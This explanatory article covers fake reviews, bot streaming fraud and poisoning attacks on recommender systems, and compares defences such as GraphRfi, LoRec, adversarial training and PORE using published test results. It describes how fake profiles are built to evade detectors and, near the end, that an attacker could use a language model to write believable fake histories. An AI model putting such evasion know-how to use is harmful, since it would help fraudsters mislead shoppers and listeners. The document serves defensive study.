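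Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of these products' reviews, most of them five-star. The deletions usually came too late to prevent the short-term gains. Half of the deleted reviews had been up for at least 53 days, while half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. The researchers didn't know which of the products' reviews were fake and couldn't see any that Amazon had blocked before publication, so the 43% isn't a detection rate.

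### Streaming fraud

Streaming services pay royalties according to the number of plays, so fake plays can earn money even if no real person hears the music. On October 6, 2026, a US court sentenced the North Carolina musician Michael Smith to 18 months in prison for exploiting this, according to the Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Smith had pleaded guilty in March to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Prosecutors had sought closer to four years, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026).

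The scheme ran from 2017 to 2024. Smith generated hundreds of thousands of songs with AI and used automated programs to play them billions of times, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. Compton (2026), in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*, reports that Smith used up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time and collected more than $8 million in royalties.

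The bots produced 80.9 million streams in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). Spread evenly over 200,000 songs, that would be about 400 plays per song, so the scheme could make a lot of money without making any one song popular.

Smith's scheme kept bringing in payments for years after a music distributor flagged his streams as abuse in March 2018, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026), which cites court papers.

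Platforms' own figures on blocked reviews, accounts or streams have a similar weakness as evidence, because they include only what the platform caught. Suppose a site blocks 9 million of 10 million fake reviews one year and 9 million of 20 million the next. Its published total stays the same, while the number that get through rises from 1 million to 11 million. These totals can also include genuine reviews that the platform blocked by mistake.

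### Rules and enforcement

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has had a specific rule against fake reviews since October 2024. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) lists six practices that it bans:

- writing, buying or selling fake reviews
- rewarding people for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative
- posting reviews by company insiders without disclosing the connection
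- running review sites that falsely appear independent
- suppressing reviews, for example by publishing only the good ones and presenting them as typical
- buying or selling fake followers, likes, views and similar signs of popularity

The last ban covers the kind of data many recommenders learn from. Each violation can cost up to $53,088, according to JD Supra's *Early Reviews Are In*.

Enforcement started slowly. In December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies it didn't name. It also cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI writing tools included one for generating consumer reviews. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes the cancellation as exceptionally rare. The FTC said it cancelled the order in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

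Larger cases followed in 2026. In April, the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements meant to make children taller, of using reviews by its own employees and vendors and rewarding customers for five-star reviews. Under the final order, the company and its two principals must pay $750,000, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Bars TruHeight Growth Claims, Imposes $750,000 Payment*. In May, the Department of Justice and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, alleging that it advertised fictitious local repair businesses and posted five-star reviews for them. They are seeking civil penalties, according to Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule*.

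In November, the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC allegations about its reviews, delivery times and the origin of its cotton, as D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*. Shein did not admit liability, but the order bars it from suppressing negative reviews. If the allegation about reviews is true, Shein itself was distorting its review data, which a defence against outside attackers wouldn't prevent.

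The FTC's rule bans these practices whether or not they affect a recommendation, and Smith's crime was taking royalties. Regulators and prosecutors therefore had little reason to investigate what any recommender had learned.

### Why a higher rating doesn't prove that the model changed

A platform can show a fake rating, or even pay royalties on a fake play, but exclude it from its recommender's training data. The recommender may also learn mainly from other signals, such as clicks or watch time.

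Even if the fake activity enters the training data, it may not affect real users unless the fake accounts resemble them, as they do in shilling attacks. Suppose a fraudster's bots play only the fraudster's songs. Matrix factorisation might then give real listeners a vector of (2, 0), the bots (0, 2) and the songs (0, 2.5). The predicted score for each song is $0\cdot 0 + 2\cdot 2.5 = 5$ for a bot but $2\cdot 0 + 0\cdot 2.5 = 0$ for a real listener, so the model recommends the songs only to bots.

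The reviewers on Facebook are more likely to affect other shoppers' recommendations, because they are real people who buy the products and presumably also shop for themselves. A researcher told Nautilus in an interview about a follow-up study that products with fake reviews get them from relatively few people. A recommender that learns from purchases might therefore link these products mostly to one another.

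Fake reviews can also change recommendations through genuine purchases. If a higher rating persuades real shoppers to buy a product, their purchases enter the data, and the recommender may start recommending that product more often. This could happen even if the platform removed every fake review before training. The evidence from He and colleagues doesn't separate these routes. They tracked search position, which may depend on ratings, the number of reviews and sales, but they didn't track which products Amazon recommended.

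Conversely, an attack can change recommendations without much effect on any visible number. In the YouTube example above, 27 fake visits would add only about 5% to the obscure video's view count but would move it ahead of Video B on Video A's list.

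## Which defences protect recommenders?

A site can try to remove fake users from its data, or train its recommender in a way that limits the harm from the ones it misses. Wang and colleagues, who reviewed 46 papers on defence, call these families data filtering and robust training. Most methods in both families are supported only by test results. One method, PORE, has a proof, but the proof doesn't cover attacks that promote a chosen item.

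### Spotting fake profiles

The simplest detectors calculate statistics for each account and look for unusual values. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection*, use the number of products a user has rated, the days between the first and last rating, the length of the username, and how many people found the user's reviews helpful. They also measure how varied the ratings are by their entropy,

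$$-\sum_r P_r \log P_r$$

where $P_r$ is the share of the user's ratings at level $r$. A user who gives only fives has an entropy of 0, and one who uses all five levels equally has 1.61. A paid reviewer might stand out on this measure, but so would a customer who only bothers to review products they love.

Other detectors look for batches of similar accounts. Principal component analysis finds the few directions in which users' tastes differ most. Suppose Ana rates two action films 1.5 points above their averages and two romances 1.5 points below, while Ben does the opposite. The main direction runs from romance to action, with Ana at 3 and Ben at −3. A fake user whose ratings are all within 0.2 points of the films' averages lies between −0.4 and 0.4. A hundred near-identical fake users like this would cluster near zero, so a detector can flag the users nearest to zero on the main directions.

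This method needs no labelled examples of fraud. But a real person with average tastes also lies near zero, and the defender has to guess how many accounts to flag. Fake users with more varied ratings, such as copied histories of real people, would be harder to catch this way.

### GraphRfi

Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues combined detection with recommendation in a system called GraphRfi, which treats users and items as a graph linked by ratings. It works as follows:

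1. Give each user a starting vector made of statistics like those above.
2. Update each user's vector from the items they rated, and each item's vector from the users who rated it, then predict the ratings.
3. Measure how far each user's actual ratings are from the predictions.
4. Give the user's vector and this error to a classifier, which estimates the probability that the user is genuine.
5. Weight the user's ratings by this probability when training the recommender.

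The system trains all its parts together, and the recommender minimises

$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(u,i)} P(u \text{ is genuine})\,(\hat r_{ui} - r_{ui})^2$$

where $|E|$ is the number of ratings, $r_{ui}$ is user $u$'s rating of item $i$ and $\hat r_{ui}$ is the prediction. If the classifier gives a user a 10% chance of being genuine, that user's ratings count a tenth as much as they otherwise would. A customer whom the classifier wrongly suspects therefore keeps some influence, whereas deleting the account would remove all of it.

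GraphRfi caught 99.2% of the fraudulent users in data from Yelp, and 98.9% of the users it flagged were fraudulent. On Amazon film reviews, the figures were 98.6% and 96.7%. But about 30% of the users in both datasets were fraudulent. The Amazon figures imply that GraphRfi flagged about 1.4% of genuine users. If only 1% of a site's users were fraudulent, then at the same error rates about 59% of the users it flagged would be genuine.

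The labels were also approximate. For Yelp, the researchers labelled users as fraudsters if Yelp's own filter had rejected any of their reviews. For Amazon, they labelled users as fraudsters if fewer than 30% of the votes on their reviews were "helpful", and as genuine if more than 70% were. The input statistics they list for GraphRfi include the ratio of helpful votes. If they used the full list on the Amazon data, the classifier could partly infer the labels from that ratio.

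GraphRfi's third step assumes that real users are more predictable than fake ones. *LoRec* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) points out that this assumption can fail against Huang and colleagues' attack on neural recommenders, which fills each fake profile with items that a recommender predicts the fake user would choose.

### When fake users carry the wrong label

GraphRfi learns to recognise fraud from users labelled as genuine or fake, but a site rarely knows which users are fake. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2022) labelled 30% of the fake users they added correctly and the other 70% as genuine. Because GraphRfi learned from these labels, the mislabelled users' suspicion scores fell during training until they were close to those of real users.

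Lai and colleagues then built a detector that treats labels as uncertain. It starts by assuming that a user labelled "genuine" has a 20% chance of being fake. When its estimate for a user becomes confident enough, it moves the label towards that estimate. The table shows how often target items appeared in users' top ten under an attack designed with full knowledge of the matrix factorisation recommender. The "fixed labels" detector assumes its labels are correct.

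| Data | Fake users | No defence | Detector with fixed labels | Detector with adjustable labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0% | 21.4% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Yelp | 1% | 70.1% | 33.9% | 30.9% |
| Yelp | 2% | 88.0% | 40.1% | 36.4% |
| Amazon films | 0% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Amazon films | 1% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 53.9% |
| Amazon films | 2% | 92.3% | 62.4% | 55.7% |

Detection helped a lot on Yelp, but most of the improvement came from using a detector at all, not from making its labels adjustable. On the Amazon data, neither detector did much against an attack with 1% fake users. Against a weaker attack on the same data with 2% fake users, adjustable labels cut the targets' hit ratio from 40.7% to 22.0%, while fixed labels only cut it to 38.2%.

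Lai and colleagues also tried deleting the 30% of fake users that they had labelled correctly. In some tests of GraphRfi, this did no better than leaving them in, probably because the detector lost its examples of fake users. A site that bans fake accounts may therefore want to keep their records to train its detector.

### LoRec

A detector trained on one kind of fake user may miss other kinds. LoRec is meant to fix this by using a language model's general knowledge of how people shop and read. It protects sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next choice from earlier ones.

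LoRec describes each user's history in words and prompts a Llama 2 model to judge how likely the user is to be a fraudster, then uses the model's internal vector instead of its written answer. A second vector summarises the user's choices and the recommender's predictions of them. LoRec trains a detector on this second vector, using simulated fake users as examples of fraud and all the site's users as examples of genuine behaviour. An extra training term pulls the two vectors together, so that the detector also uses information from the language model.

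The site's users may include some real attackers, so LoRec adjusts each user's influence on the recommender at regular intervals. Users with more points have more influence. Each time, LoRec compares every user's suspicion score with the average, takes one point from each user above the average, and shares those points equally among the users below the average.

Suppose 20 of 100 users are above the average in each round. Those 20 lose one point each, and the other 80 gain 0.25. After five rounds, a genuine user who was above the average once has lost one point and regained it. A fake user who was above it four times is down 3.75 points. If everyone started at zero, LoRec's formula would give the genuine user a weight of 1 and the fake user a weight of about 0.05.

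Some users score above the average even without an attack, so LoRec always reduces the weight of some users. The proof that it reduces the weight of fake users on average assumes that they score higher on average than genuine users, which an attacker would try to prevent.

In the main tests, the attacker added 1% fake users to promote five obscure items that no user had seen in their top 50 before the attack. The table shows the average share of genuine users who saw each target in their top 50 after the attack. The data came from 61,521 Amazon users who had reviewed video games. The last two columns show the optimised attacks of Huang and colleagues and of Tang and colleagues. Adversarial training is a robust training method described below.

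| Defence | Random profiles | Bandwagon profiles | Huang and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89% | 0.90% | 0.46% | 0.86% |
| GraphRfi | 0.82% | 0.90% | 0.51% | 0.95% |
| Adversarial training | 0.38% | 0.76% | 0.45% | 0.36% |
| Language model's vector only | 0.30% | 0.24% | 0.32% | 0.43% |
| LoRec | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

LoRec and GraphRfi both trained on bandwagon profiles as their examples of fraud. LoRec cut the number of genuine users who saw each target from about 556 to 65 when attackers used bandwagon profiles, and it also worked against the other three attacks. GraphRfi had little effect on any of the four.

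LoRec hardly changed recommendation quality when there was no attack. On a dataset of news clicks, the hit ratio for articles that users really chose was 11.33% with LoRec and 11.29% without it. LoRec could still harm a few people with unusual tastes without changing this average much. If it halved the hit ratio for 1% of users, the overall figure would fall by only about 0.06 percentage points. LoRec also requires the site to run a language model over every user's history.

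### Adversarial training

Robust training doesn't require a site to identify fake users. The best-known version for recommenders, adversarial personalised ranking, makes the recommender practise against small changes to its own numbers. *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (2023) describes it as a game between two players, one that changes the user and item vectors to cause as much error as possible, and one that trains the vectors to keep the error low. The recommender minimises

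$$L(\theta) + \lambda L(\theta + \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \arg\max_{\|\Delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta + \Delta)$$

where $\theta$ contains all the vectors, $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change and $\lambda$ sets how much the practice counts.

For example, a recommender might score a film Dev likes at 1.2 and another film at 1.0. Lowering the first score and raising the second by 0.15 each would reverse their order. Training against such changes might push the scores to 1.4 and 0.9, so that the same change would no longer reverse them.

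Adversarial training is only an indirect defence, because fake users don't change the model's vectors directly. Zhang, Sun and colleagues argue in *LoRec* that it is also designed for the wrong kind of attack. It trains the model against changes that make recommendations worse overall, while most attackers want to promote one item and may barely affect the other recommendations.

Wu and colleagues proposed adversarial poisoning training in 2021. According to Lai and colleagues, it uses influence functions to choose "defence users", which are added to the data to make a matrix factorisation model more robust. The site in effect uses an attacker's technique to defend itself. Lai and colleagues say the method is hard to extend to graph-based neural recommenders because estimating the matrix $H$ in an influence function becomes too complex.

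In *Improving the Shortest Plank*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried to make adversarial training more selective. When they attacked recommenders trained on Gowalla data, most users never saw a target item in their top 50. Those who did tended to be users whose choices the recommender already predicted well. This may be because a model that learns a user's patterns closely also learns the false patterns that fake users add to them.

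Their method, vulnerability-aware adversarial training, therefore starts each stage of training by comparing the recommender's error for each user with the average error. It allows larger changes to the vectors of users with below-average error and smaller changes for everyone else. It then finds the most harmful changes within those limits and trains the recommender to withstand them.

The published formula for the size of the changes appears to have a sign the wrong way round. For a user with error $L_u$ and an average error of $\bar L$, it multiplies the maximum change by

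$$g = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar L}{L_u - \bar L}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A user with half the average error would get 0.12 and one with twice the average error 0.73, the opposite of what the method intends. Reversing the sign gives 0.88 and 0.27.

The table shows results on Gowalla for a matrix factorisation recommender with 1% fake users and five obscure target venues. As before, the middle columns give the share of users who saw a target in their top 50. The last column shows recommendation quality without an attack, measured by the top-20 hit ratio for venues that users visited.

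| Defence | Random profiles | Bandwagon profiles | Huang and colleagues | Tang and colleagues | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15% | 0.12% | 0.20% | 0.25% | 11.4% |
| GraphRfi | 0.16% | 0.15% | 0.17% | 0.21% | 10.4% |
| Adversarial personalised ranking | 0.20% | 0.18% | 0.03% | 0.26% | 13.1% |
| Vulnerability-aware training | 0.12% | 0.10% | 0.03% | 0.10% | 13.4% |

The new method was the only one in the table that reduced exposure under all four attacks. It also improved recommendation quality, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less overfitting (learning accidental details of the training data). The ordinary version improved quality almost as much but made three of the attacks slightly more effective, so better recommendations do not show that a defence is working.

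Defences can also make an attack more effective. One method in the same study discards interactions that don't seem to fit the user. With a graph-based recommender and Yelp data, it increased the exposure achieved by Tang and colleagues' attack from 1.8% to 6.0%. Optimised fake users may match the patterns the recommender has learned better than some real users do, in which case the filter would remove real interactions and keep fake ones.

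### PORE

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) built *PORE*, the first recommender with a proven limit on the damage fake users can do. Like the certified defences for classifiers, it trains many models on different parts of the data and combines their votes. In the main tests on the smaller MovieLens dataset, PORE trained 100,000 recommenders, each on 200 users chosen at random from the 943. Each recommender suggested one film to each of its 200 users, and PORE then recommended the ten films with the most votes for each user.

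The guarantee has the form $(e, r)$. If an attacker adds at most $e$ fake users, at least $r$ of the ten films PORE would have recommended to a user stay on that user's list, whatever ratings the fake users give. PORE calculates $r$ separately for each user. It estimates the vote shares from a sample of all possible groups, so the guarantees hold with 99.9% confidence.

The proof relies on some groups containing no fake users. Let $q$ be the share of a user's groups that are free of them. In the best case for the defender, the clean groups split their votes equally among the $r$ protected films, giving each a share of $q/r$. To push one of these films off the list, the attacker needs $11 - r$ other films to match it, and can give each of those at most $(1-q)/(11-r)$. The protected films stay ahead only if

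$$\frac{q}{r} > \frac{1-q}{11-r}, \quad \text{or} \quad r < 11q$$

This is an upper limit on what PORE's theorem can guarantee with these settings. The actual guarantees are lower because the clean groups don't all agree on the same few films.

| Fake users | Share of groups without fake users | Most films that PORE could guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 8 of 10 |
| 3 | 49% | 5 of 10 |
| 5 | 31% | 3 of 10 |
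| 10 | 9% | 1 of 10 |
| 11 | 7% | 0 of 10 |

The guarantee therefore no longer holds when fake users reach about 1% of real ones. On the larger MovieLens dataset, with 6,040 users and groups of 500, the same calculation gives a limit of 27 fake users, or less than 0.5%. Many of the attacks described earlier used 1% or more.

Smaller groups are less likely to contain a fake user. With groups of 50 on the smaller dataset, PORE could in principle protect up to six films against ten fake users. But each recommender would learn from a quarter as many people, so its suggestions would tend to be less accurate.

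Without an attack, PORE's recommendations were about as good as those of an ordinary recommender. With an item-based method, 33.3% of its top ten on the smaller dataset were films that users had rated, compared with 33.1% for a single recommender. On the larger dataset, the figures were 26.3% and 27.0%. These results come from groups of 300 and 1,000 users, larger than in the main settings, but Jia and colleagues report similar quality with other group sizes. Larger groups give stronger guarantees against very few fake users, but the guarantees weaken faster as the number of fake users grows. The greater drawback is the computation needed to train thousands of recommenders. For a dataset of 10 million ratings, the researchers cut the number from 100,000 to 1,000.

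PORE also needs clean data to calculate its guarantees, and a site that fake users have already entered may not have any. More importantly, PORE only limits how many good recommendations an attack can remove. If nine of the ten films on each user's list are safe, an attacker can still put a target item in the tenth place on every list. Jia and colleagues leave to future work the problem of limiting how many users see a target item.

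### Why the results are hard to compare

Results for the same defence vary widely between studies. GraphRfi looked nearly perfect in its own study, where it learned from labels for 80% of users and the robustness tests measured errors in predicted ratings instead of how many people saw a target item. It had little effect in the LoRec tests, where its only examples of fraud were bandwagon profiles. Adversarial personalised ranking raised recommendation quality by 15% in the Gowalla tests but lowered it by 9% with the sequential recommender on news data.

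Many tests also used attacks that barely worked. With no defence, the strongest attack in the Gowalla table put each target in front of about 73 of 29,858 genuine users, although the attacker had created about 300 accounts. Vulnerability-aware training cut this to about 31. That is a large relative improvement, but it is weak evidence of how the training would perform against an attack that reaches most users. The attack by Lai and colleagues reached most users, and their best defence still left targets in the top ten for 56% of Amazon users.

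Nguyen and colleagues reviewed more than 40 countermeasures in 2024 and found that researchers had not systematically matched them to the attacks they could stop. Shared software could make fairer comparisons easier. *RecAD* (2023) introduces a library of attacks and defences, and *Towards Robust Recommendation* includes a library for measuring robustness. Some newer attack studies also test existing defences. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) did so with two types of recommender.

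A standard set of attacks would still not test a defence against attackers who study it and change their methods. *Improving the Shortest Plank* includes one such test, using a version of Huang and colleagues' attack that takes the defence into account. The paper's text describes vulnerability-aware training as doing better against this version, but its tables show exposure rising slightly, from 0.028% to 0.033%. The defence therefore remained effective, though against only one adapted attack. LoRec was not tested against any attack designed to fool its language model. An attacker could use a similar model to write more believable histories, as Gu and colleagues later did with their simulated customers.
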